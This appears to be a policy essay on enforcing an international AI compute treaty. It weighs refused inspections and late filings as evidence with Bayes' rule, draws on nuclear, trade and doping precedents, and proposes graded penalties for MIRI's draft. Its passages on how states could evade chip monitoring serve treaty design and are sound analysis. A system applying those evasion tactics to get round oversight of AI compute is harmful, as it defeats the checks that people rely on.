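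The seller also cannot lie. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* describes the condition as antifraud law strong enough to stop sellers from lying. A state, by contrast, can file a false register and go unpunished for years, as Syria did with its chemical declaration. The buyers also know that the seller has counted the apples, whereas a government may not know what a company has installed in a rented hall.

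Real sellers also often don't behave as the theory predicts. In 1998 the American restaurant trade strongly opposed a rule requiring every restaurant in Los Angeles County to display its hygiene grade. If the theory held, all but the dirtiest restaurants would already have been advertising their grades.

The biggest problem with treating a refusal as evidence of cheating is that inspections can also harm honest states by exposing their secrets. Suppose five of 100 states are cheating and always refuse inspection. If all 95 honest states accept, every refusal comes from a cheat. If five honest states also refuse, to protect valuable secrets, half the refusals are innocent. Other governments will then hesitate to treat a refusal as an admission, so refusing has milder consequences and honest states with smaller secrets start to do it. Once 20 honest states refuse, only one refusal in five comes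 from a cheat.

### Refusals and late filings under Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change someone's belief in a claim. It starts from their *prior*, the probability they gave the claim before seeing the evidence, and adjusts it according to how much more often the evidence turns up when the claim is true than when it is false.

The numbers that follow are invented. Consider 1,000 cases, each of them one state in one year, and a prior of 5 per cent, so that the state is breaking the limits in 50 cases and keeping them in 950. Violators refuse an inspection 60 per cent of the time and compliant states 2 per cent. The probability that a state which refuses is a violator is then

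0.60 × 0.05 ÷ (0.60 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.95) = 0.030 ÷ 0.049 ≈ 61 per cent.

Late filing is much more common among honest states, so it proves much less.

| What the verifying body records | How often violators do it | How often compliant states do it | Cases among 50 violators | Cases among 950 compliant states | Chance that the state is a violator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused inspection | 60% | 2% | 30 | 19 | 61% |
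| Late filing | 50% | 30% | 25 | 285 | 8% |
| Refused inspection, once penalties apply | 10% | 1% | 5 | 9.5 | 34% |

A late filing raises the estimated probability of a substantive breach only from 5 to 8 per cent. A refusal raises it about twelvefold, to 61 per cent, which would justify an urgent inquiry. But 19 of the 49 refusals come from states that kept the limits. A council using the balance of probabilities, the standard Carlson proposes for the IAEA's Board, could find a state in breach on a refusal alone and would be wrong in about four cases out of ten. For a refusal to give 95 per cent confidence, compliant states could refuse no more than about once in 600 cases.

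The answer also depends on the prior probability of a violation. Someone who started at 1 per cent would put the chance of a violation at 23 per cent after the same refusal, while a suspicious rival who started at 50 per cent would put it at 97 per cent. Washington and Beijing could therefore agree on every fact about a refused inspection and still disagree about how likely a violation was.

The last row of the table shows what may happen when penalties deter refusals. The refusal rate falls from 60 to 10 per cent among violators and from 2 to 1 per cent among compliant states. Only 34 per cent of refusals then come from violators, and nine violators in ten never refuse, so a refusal is weaker evidence of a violation than it was before.

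This result depends on the assumption that penalties deter violators from refusing inspections more than they deter honest states with secrets. If penalties cut both refusal rates by the same proportion, the probability of a violation after a refusal would still be 61 per cent. If violators kept refusing because inspectors would certainly find proof, while honest states gave in, a refusal would be stronger evidence of a violation. The first, pessimistic assumption is plausible at a data centre, because a violator that can erase its records in minutes has little to fear from letting inspectors in a day later.

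Even so, penalties for refusing inspection may help the treaty despite making refusal weaker evidence of a violation, mainly because of what inspectors can find on site. Before the penalties, inspectors got into the sites of 20 out of 50 violators, and afterwards they get into 45. If inspectors recognise a violation half the time, they catch about 22 violators instead of 10. If they recognise one in ten, they catch four or five instead of two, and about 40 violators pass an inspection and look more innocent than before.

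### Silence before a court

In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters and 45 sailors died. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines, and Albania said it knew nothing about them. According to the summary in the International Court of Justice's *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949), the judges held Albania responsible by 11 votes to 5.

The court's full judgment, *The Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949), holds that a state's control of its territory does not by itself create a presumption that it knew of every unlawful act there, or shift the burden of proof. But because that control often keeps the victim from getting direct proof, the victim may rely more freely on inferences, as long as they "leave no room for reasonable doubt". The court gives special weight to a series of linked facts that lead to a single conclusion.

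Albania's silence was one of a series of facts from which the court concluded that Albania must have known about the minefield. Its government watched the channel closely and had fired on passing ships. When the British found the minefield, it protested against their minesweeping but not against the mines, and it did not warn ships or open an inquiry. The judges also sent naval experts to an Albanian lookout post, where they saw and heard a boat without lights on a moonless night. The minelayers had needed at least two hours and had passed within about 500 metres of the shore.

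In the Corfu Channel case, Britain accused Albania of arranging for Yugoslav ships to lay the mines. The International Court of Justice did not accept the accusation, because so grave a charge needed more certainty than Britain had offered.

Britain also withheld information from the court, citing naval secrecy when asked for the orders given to its warships. The judges drew no adverse conclusion, because the ships' actions showed that the passage was innocent. The court therefore held a refusal against one government but not the other, depending on the rest of the evidence.

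An editorial comment on the judgment, also titled *Corfu Channel Case*, argued that the looser rules on evidence in practice shifted the burden of proof. That may be fair, since Albania lost partly because it failed to explain itself. The court held that a state may have to account for an unlawful act on its territory and cannot simply plead ignorance. An AI treaty could borrow that duty to explain without adding a presumption of guilt. MIRI's draft comes close to this, because a party that receives a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. A clerk could certify that a party did not answer, but could not certify that an answer was honest.

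A refusal that, on its own, indicates a 61 per cent probability of a substantive breach would fall well short of the court's standard. A refusal combined with missing chips in the sales records, a new power line and a technician's account might meet it.

### Silence in trade and sport

Trade law goes further than the court did. World Trade Organization rules let a country impose extra duties on goods that foreign companies sell there at unfairly low prices. If a company withholds information from the investigators, they may decide on the "facts available", which often means figures from the domestic industry that complained. A company that does not cooperate may therefore get a worse result than if it had. This works much like a presumption, but it fills a gap in the evidence and does not create an offence. Investigators must also treat second-hand figures with special caution.

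The WTO's appeals judges limited the practice in a 2001 case about Japanese steel. The United States had rejected figures that two steelmakers sent after its deadline, and the judges ruled that it should have considered whether the figures had arrived within a reasonable period. They also ruled that the United States had wrongly penalised a third steelmaker for failing to get data from a joint venture that would not cooperate. A strict AI trigger would face both problems. If a deadline must allow exceptions for good reasons, a clerk can no longer apply it alone, and a government may be no better able than the steelmaker to force a company to hand over its records.

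Anti-doping rules treat refusing a test as an offence, and nobody has to show that the athlete took anything. An athlete who refuses without a compelling reason normally faces a four-year ban, the same as for deliberate doping, so a doped athlete has no reason to refuse a test rather than fail it. The ban is also longer than the usual one for whereabouts failures.

The Chinese swimmer Sun Yang tested this rule in 2018, when he stopped a test at his home because he doubted the testers' credentials, and his entourage destroyed the container holding his blood. One tribunal cleared him. The Court of Arbitration for Sport later banned him for tampering and, after a second hearing, set the ban at four years and three months. The arguments were about paperwork and authority, and nobody had to decide whether he had doped. A state accused of refusing inspectors would probably argue about the same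 things.

Sport can punish refusing a drug test as severely as failing one because a blood sample reveals few of an athlete's legitimate secrets. A data centre holds many, so an AI treaty that punished a refused inspection as severely as a banned run would punish some honest states very heavily. If the penalty for refusal were much lighter, violators could refuse inspection to avoid the heavier one.

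### Iraq, South Korea and Iran since June 2025

Iraq obstructed inspectors both when it had banned weapons and when it did not, so the obstruction was almost no evidence either way. By 1997 the proper grounds for suspecting Iraq were its earlier lies. Presuming a substantive breach from the obstruction would have been worse, because Iraq had secretly destroyed its undeclared chemical stocks in 1991 and could not easily prove it afterwards. It would have been wrongly found to be keeping weapons that no longer existed.

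Iraq's obstruction is better treated as an offence in itself than as evidence of weapons. The officials who kept inspectors out deserved the 1997 travel ban whether or not Iraq had weapons. The December 1998 bombing targeted the weapons programmes, so it relied on obstruction as evidence that they existed. Scher and colleagues cite that bombing as a precedent for Protective Actions, but it also shows their risk, because the attackers had to infer what the inspectors had been unable to see.

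South Korea is on Goldschmidt's list of states whose refusals pointed to undeclared activity, but that activity turned out to be a few small experiments with no sign of military involvement. The refusal was good evidence of another procedural breach but poor evidence of a weapons programme. Similarly, inspectors who found an unregistered cluster behind a locked door at a data centre could wrongly assume that it had trained a banned model, when it had only been answering customers' questions.

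South Korea could have rebutted a presumption, because its government cooperated fully and the material still existed for inspectors to measure. But rebuttal would have taken about three years, until the IAEA's conclusion for 2007, and sanctions suited to a bomb programme would have applied in the meantime. A modest penalty for the missing declarations would have matched what South Korea did. ElBaradei said in November 2002 that responses might differ from case to case but that the approach to noncompliance should always be "zero tolerance". Goldschmidt thinks the IAEA should have applied this to South Korea by calling its failures noncompliance.

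Iran is the hardest of the three cases, because the attacks of June 2025 made its refusals weaker evidence of a violation. A government that had moved its enriched uranium to a secret plant would keep inspectors away, but so might one that feared inspections would give its enemies a list of targets. If violators would refuse 90 per cent of the time after such an attack and compliant states 80 per cent, a refusal would raise a 5 per cent prior probability of violation to only 5.6 per cent. Given Iran's record, its prior should be far higher than 5 per cent, but the refusal adds little to it.

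War is a weaker excuse for refusing inspections at sites that were not bombed, so Iran's refusals there are better evidence of concealment than its refusals at bombed sites. Fear of another strike could still be an innocent explanation.

A presumption of breach would require Iran to show where its uranium is. Iran could rebut the presumption because uranium, unlike a finished computation, still exists for inspectors to weigh, but doing so would tell its attackers where to strike. Paragraph 19 of the safeguards agreements already allows something similar to this presumption. For the reactors and workshops that escaped damage, it would be simpler to make refusing access an offence. The IAEA could then record each refusal without deciding where the uranium had gone, if the rule excused damaged sites one at a time and required Iran to account on paper for whatever was inside them.

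## How automatic triggers could be exploited, and how a graded rule would work

If a treaty penalises a missed declaration or a refused inspection without a vote, every government knows in advance what to avoid and what it might provoke a rival into doing. Inspected states, their accusers and the staff who record breaches would all have reasons to manipulate the rule. Governments have already tried several of the possible tactics under other treaties.

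### What an inspected state could do

The easiest way to exploit an automatic trigger is to file a declaration on time that says nothing useful. The Atlantic tuna commission's guidelines (ICCAT, 2015) require members to fill in a grid with a row for each fish stock and a column for each type of gear, entering a one for some catch and a zero for none. Staff then list each member's data as complete, incomplete or missing. A chip register could have a row for each licensed operator and a column for each type of chip. A zero would be a claim that inspectors could later disprove, and a blank would count as a missing register.

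A grid does nothing about false figures. In November 2025 an observer group told ICCAT that the gap between reported and observed discards of critically endangered oceanic whitetip sharks was "alarmingly high" (ICCAT 2025).

Overlapping reporting duties also help a state that wants to evade them. An ICCAT document calls the reporting requirements for tropical tuna "somewhat conflicting", because some members must file quarterly, monthly and weekly reports on the same fish. In MIRI's draft, one movement of chips could appear in a transfer notice, a register and a record of chip production, so a state could claim it had sent the missing figure under another heading. A trigger should therefore depend on one document with one deadline.

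A state could exploit a cure period by filing late every time. Suppose the treaty allows 14 days' grace on each quarterly register. A state that uses all of it is late for 56 days a year, and during those days nobody can compare its new figures with the old ones. If 2,000 H100s had left its declared sites without notice, they could finish a training run at the draft's prohibited level in about 12 days.

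A state can also refuse inspectors, clean the site and then invite them in. According to Ford, Iran's government razed the site at Lavisan and carted away the topsoil. At a data centre, a state could destroy evidence by deleting files. If a penalty ends as soon as the state admits inspectors, a violator can keep them out until the evidence is gone.

Finally, a state can leave the treaty. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended it in June, one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving and claimed that it needed only one more day. MIRI's draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the state must hand over its covered clusters or make them permanently inoperable. A government that wants to leave to train large models has little reason to do either. Scher and colleagues mention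 a stronger option that they left out of the text. New chips could carry hardware locks that need regular approval from several parties, so a departing state's chips would stop working once the others withheld approval.

### What accusers could do

A government that knows a rival's codebreakers share a building with AI chips could request an inspection there, expecting the rival to refuse. If a refusal automatically cut off the rival's chip imports, the accuser would win an embargo without proving a violation. Heavier automatic penalties would make such requests more attractive.

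Penalizing accusers whose inspections find nothing would discourage bad-faith requests, but it would also discourage honest ones. States already seem reluctant to make accusations, and no government has yet requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. It would be better to let states register sensitive sites in advance, each with a written plan for managed access. The plan might let inspectors count chips and check network cables with all screens turned off. Inspectors could then ask only for what the host had already agreed to, and a host that refused would be breaking its own plan.

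Accusers may also want an inspection to learn about other matters, as Iraq alleged of UNSCOM. This problem affected the 1963 test-ban talks. Seismometers could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted seven inspections a year, while Khrushchev offered three. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) uses this dispute to argue that better monitoring can also mean better spying. Even if records show only that a data centre stayed below a limit, a rival might combine them with satellite images and hiring data to work out how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computing is. Stored records may reveal more as analysis tools improve.

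Daley's remedy is *filterability*. The answer to the compliance question should be technically separable from all other information, and the host should be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. He says nobody knows yet whether this would work against a determined state.

MIRI's draft would make it difficult to filter what inspectors learn. Inspectors may pass on to the Executive Council only what is relevant to the agreement, but a later paragraph requires the verifying body to give the United States and China all the information it receives or generates, unfiltered. An inspector's notes on a French or Indian data centre could therefore reach Washington and Beijing as soon as the body had them, which would give a third country a defensible reason to refuse an inspection.

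*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) distinguishes declarations of what chips are doing, which would contain a laboratory's core secrets, from declarations of who owns the chips and where they are, which are less useful to a competitor. A state has fewer good excuses for failing to declare ownership and location, so an automatic trigger is safer for those declarations.

### Why a verifying body might not record a breach

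ElBaradei avoided the word "noncompliance" in 2003 because of what would follow, and any official whose signature starts a penalty has the same temptation. The Atlantic tuna rule shows that this temptation can arise even over fishing. In the same statement of November 2025, the observers counted nine members that had sent no shark data and pointed out that the rule required the commission to ban them immediately from keeping the species concerned. The committee may have done so at that meeting, but an automatic rule would not depend on reminders. Under the 2015 guidelines, staff only report whose data are missing, and a committee of governments then names the offenders.

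The Indian Ocean Tuna Commission's equivalent rule is weaker. After a review, the commission "may consider" a ban, according to its *Implementation of Reporting Obligations of Nominal Catch Data* (2024), so members can leave a breach unpunished without breaking the commission's rules.

In MIRI's draft, the verifying body's staff would depend heavily on the United States and China, the two states they most need to watch for breaches. The Executive Council appoints the body's director-general, can recall that person at any time, and provides the regular budget.

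### What MIRI's draft leaves to a vote

Under the draft, a training run can be refused (Article IV) and unverified chips can be switched off (Article VII) without a finding of violation. When the verifying body's staff check the data for a proposed run, they work under supervision, a log records what they open, and inspectors may not carry storage devices out of the building.

Whether these powers would work against a great power depends on what happens when Washington and Beijing disagree.

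| Power in the draft | What sets it off | Result if the two countries disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse a training run (Article IV) | Too little access to data, or an objection from either country's inspector | The run does not start |
| Switch off chips (Article VII) | The verifying body lacks assurance about their use | The chips may stay on, because either country can veto the body's decisions |
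| Find a violation and respond to it (Article XI) | A determination by the Executive Council | There is no finding |
| Protective Actions (Article XII) | "Credible evidence" of work towards superintelligence | The acting state may go ahead, and the later review ends in deadlock |

Article IV is the strongest of the four because a deadlock prevents the run. A state that hides its data gets no permission, and nobody has to declare it a violator. But an American or Chinese inspector may withhold approval without giving a reason or meeting a deadline, and could delay a rival's harmless drug-discovery model for months. A list of permitted grounds for refusal and a deadline for answering would reduce that danger.

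Article VII could work in a similar way if permission to run a large cluster expired every 30 days. The verifying body would renew it whenever the monitors had reported and the seals were intact, without asking the Council. A veto could then no longer keep unverified chips running, and a rival could not block renewal for chips that had passed these checks.

Article XII leaves the most to one government's discretion. The draft does not specify who judges whether evidence is credible, so in practice the state that wants to act would decide. Under the draft, that state should publish its purpose and targets, but it can wait until security permits. Other parties promise not to retaliate against measured actions. The Council reviews the action afterwards, but if the United States or China carried it out, the Council could not make a finding against that country without its agreement.

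A recorded refusal could therefore become a pretext for an attack, and an accuser might request an inspection to create one. In the earlier invented example illustrating Bayes' rule, two in five refusals came from states that had kept the limits. The treaty should specify that a procedural breach is never credible evidence by itself.

### Five design choices

These weaknesses are a reason to prefer a graded rule, in which consequences start small and grow if the breach continues. Daley recommends graduated consequences for AI, such as more inspections or a suspension of reciprocal market access. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes sending "serious or repeated" violations to an international enforcement body, which could lead to export controls and a loss of access to shared computing. An automatic rule could cover repeated violations, since they can be counted, but not serious ones,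 since someone has to judge how serious a violation is.

The early consequences should restore verification, and punishment should come only later. If a register is missing, inspectors count the chips. If the host shuts inspectors out, the chips stay off until monitors are in place. An honest state loses little, a violator loses the secrecy or computing it wanted, and an accuser gains less by provoking a refusal. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) makes the related point that secure hardware used only for verification gives states no new coercive power, whereas a global system for controlling computing could be badly abused.

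The consequences should also be quick to reverse. When a member of the Atlantic tuna commission sends its missing data, staff check them and promptly tell the member that it may resume fishing. The governments' committee reviews that decision at its next annual meeting and can reimpose the ban. A chip cluster idle for two weeks can restart, but a state cannot easily recover chips it has surrendered. Article XI of MIRI's draft includes the surrender of hardware among the Council's options, and that decision should stay with the Council.

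The cure period should shorten each time a state is late again. Suppose a state gets 14 days for its first late register within two years, seven for the second, two for the third, and none after that. A state that used every cure period in full would then be late for 23 days in a year, instead of 56 with a fixed 14-day period.

The cure period should arguably also get shorter as the treaty ages. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that have paused AI development, with the follower six months behind and computing power still doubling every six months. A follower that starts cheating immediately needs 12 months to catch the frozen leader, but it needs only 8.6 months if it starts after a year and 5.7 if it starts after two. A rule that allowed a year to detect cheating and respond would be adequate at the start but too slow a year later. A 14-day cure period uses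 4 per cent of the initial 12 months but 8 per cent of the 5.7 months. Gan chose his numbers to illustrate a scenario, so they support shortening the period over time more than they support any particular schedule.

An *exception for inability* should apply only if the state proves that it could not comply, and should not excuse it from verification. Barbados admitted to ICCAT that it had not adequately dealt with its reporting failures, and pointed to a study of its shark catch that had begun in 2014. A small fisheries office may need years to learn which sharks its boats land. But an excuse that lasts for years defeats the purpose of the duty, so a state that proves inability should have to let inspectors do the work instead. A government that merely claims inability would gain nothing, because the inspectors would come anyway.

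A *panel* of three technical experts, none of them from the accusing or accused state, should have 48 hours to rule on whether the event happened, such as whether the register had arrived by midnight or whether the team was at the gate at the deadline. The panel would not consider why, except to check a short list of excuses such as a closed airport. The staff would then never have to decide whether a state deserved the consequence. To prevent a government from blocking appointments, as the United States did with the WTO's appeals body, the parties could agree on the list of experts when they sign and let each one serve until a successor takes over.

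### A missed register, day by day

This example and the next are hypothetical. They add the graded rule to MIRI's draft and keep its limits of 36 hours for acknowledging a complaint and five days for clarifying it. The other figures are invented. The examples also let the verifying body send the complaint. In the draft, only a state can do that, so an unpopular state would get more complaints than a powerful one.

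Suppose a country has 20,000 H100s in 12 declared sites, and its quarterly register is due by the end of day 0.

- *Day 1.* At midnight the register has not arrived. The body records this and sends a notice, which starts both time limits.
- *Day 2.* The acknowledgement is due by noon. The ministry replies on time that its database has failed.
- *Day 5.* The clarification is due by midnight. The ministry asks for three more weeks. Nobody has to decide whether it is telling the truth.
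- *Day 14.* The cure period ends at midnight. If the register had arrived by then, the body would have recorded a first breach and done nothing else.
- *Day 15.* The panel has confirmed that no register came. The body stops approving transfers of AI chips into, out of and within the country, so that the previous register stays usable as a baseline. Inspectors start counting chips at the declared sites.
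- *Day 25.* The inspectors finish, and their count replaces the missing register. If they have found all 20,000 chips, transfers resume the next day. The ministry still has to send its own figures, and it will have only seven days' grace next time.

Under the draft as written, the matter would go to the Executive Council after day 5 if another party pursued it, and nothing more would happen unless the United States and China agreed.

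Now suppose the inspectors find only 19,200 chips. The 800 missing chips are now a bigger problem than the late register. The previous register is 115 days old, so the missing chips have had time to complete three runs at the prohibited level and almost all of a fourth. The freeze on transfers continues, and the body has a good reason to ask where the chips went. Under the draft's rule on broken chips, the state could not explain the gap by saying it had scrapped them.

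### A refused inspection, hour by hour

Suppose the missing chips turn out to be in a rented hall with 200 others. At 9 a.m. on day 0, the Council calls a challenge inspection.

| Time | What happens | Consequence under the graded rule |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0, 9 a.m. | The state receives notice | Officials watch the hall and may search people and vehicles leaving it |
| Day 1, 9 a.m. | The 24 hours end, and guards keep the team out | The body orders the hall's chips off for 48 hours |
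| Day 1, 9 p.m. | The acknowledgement is due, 36 hours after the notice | None, if it arrives |
| Day 3, 9 a.m. | The panel confirms the refusal | The chips must stay off until monitors are working inside |
| Day 5, 9 a.m. | The clarification is due | If the state offers a chip count and network monitors, the team goes in |
| Day 6 | The hall is still closed | Chip transfers to the state stop, and extra visits to its declared sites do not count towards its yearly limit of 20 |
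| Day 15 | The hall is still closed | The body refuses new training runs in the state above the monitored level |
| Day 30 | The hall is still closed | The Council votes on sanctions, while the earlier measures continue |

The order to switch off comes before the panel's ruling because the chips would otherwise keep computing during the dispute. At half speed, a hall with a thousand H100s completes about 4 per cent of a prohibited run in 24 hours. If the accuser waited five days for clarification before requesting an inspection, the hall would complete about 26 per cent before the deadline for access, and a hall with 4,000 chips could finish the run. Clarification and inspection should therefore run at the same time. Article X allows a state to request an inspection directly, but Article XI also describes a slower route in which the request follows an unsatisfactory reply.

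A team outside the building can infer whether the chips are off from a meter on the power line and a thermal camera, which would also reveal a generator. If the state refused the meter, the body could treat the chips as running and apply the day 6 measures immediately. Article VII may need rewording to cover this, since its monitoring paragraph refers to declared clusters and this hall is undeclared.

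Suppose the state opens the hall on day 12, after deleting every log. The inspectors may never learn what the chips did before day 1. The rule would still not reward the delay, because the chips would have been off for 11 days and would restart only under monitors that stayed for, say, six months. An honest state that had been protecting a customer's secrets would have to accept the same monitors, which is a real burden, but it would not have to prove what its chips had done.

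The same steps would limit the damage if the accuser had wanted a refusal all along, because the accuser would have closed only one hall for a few days. If the host had registered a managed-access plan, it could have kept the hall open by using the plan within the first 24 hours.

### The case for a harsher rule

A violator might accept these consequences. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, a thousand idle chips cost their owner $48,000 a day, or about $1.4 million a month. That would do little to deter a government that believed a more capable model would give it a lasting military advantage. The harm may also be permanent, because the government can copy the trained model to a drive and keep it no matter how many chips it later switches off. Daley writes that a system provides "information, not a warning" if it detects a banned run only after someone has trained and copied the model.

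Gan's model adds to this concern. In his example, the cheapest monitoring that would deter a follower from cheating catches it in time in only 32 per cent of cases. The follower is still deterred because a leader that catches it will restart its own programme, leaving the follower in a risky race and worse off than if it had complied. A rule that takes a month to reach a vote on sanctions might weaken that threat. A harsher rule might stop all large training in a state on the day it refuses inspectors, or free the other parties from their own limits.

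But a larger penalty would make every exploit above more tempting. Accusers would gain more from a baited refusal, and officials would hesitate longer before recording one. Releasing the other parties from the limits would also bring back the race that the treaty exists to prevent. Gan's argument supports a quick response more than a severe one. His model assumes that findings are truthful, whereas after a refused inspection the other parties simply don't know what is in the building. In the example, the hall must shut down within 24 hours of the notice. Drafters worried about a fast cheat could shorten that deadline before enlarging the penalty.

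### The case for leaving consequences to a vote

Governments that decide case by case can allow for circumstances the treaty's drafters didn't foresee. They can treat a state that can't admit inspectors to a bombed site differently from one that refuses to admit them, or go easy on a new government that has just exposed its predecessor's cheating. They can also offer leniency in exchange for cooperation, as the Europeans tried to do with Iran.

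Some evidence also suggests that political conditions matter more than the text. *Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scored the verification rules of 31 arms-control agreements from 0 to 100, partly on whether inspections start automatically or a state can delay or reject them. The highest scores went to agreements such as START I (58.7) and New START (56.8), in which Washington and Moscow had equal reason and ability to demand strict checks of each other. Agreements among many states had weaker verification even where the weapons were as dangerous. The scores come from a two-day research event and depend on weights the researchers chose. They also measure only what a treaty says, and Russia stopped New START inspections in 2022 despite that treaty's second-highest score.

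Wan and colleagues think that reporting duties and triggers would transfer to AI more easily than deep access to systems and training data. Daley doubts that any technical rule can settle how much uncertainty is acceptable. Opponents of a full nuclear test ban correctly pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion in a large underground cavity, but they emphasised the assumptions that made this look easiest. Opponents of an AI treaty could do the same with cure periods and panels, describing a way to evade each clause until the negotiations failed. A treaty that left consequences to a vote would give them less to attack.

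The argument for discretion is strongest for sanctions and military action, which are hard to reverse and rest on judgements about intent. It is much weaker for counting chips or keeping them switched off until monitors are in place. Discretion also requires a council that can reach a decision, and MIRI's two-member Council could not reach one about either member without that member's consent.
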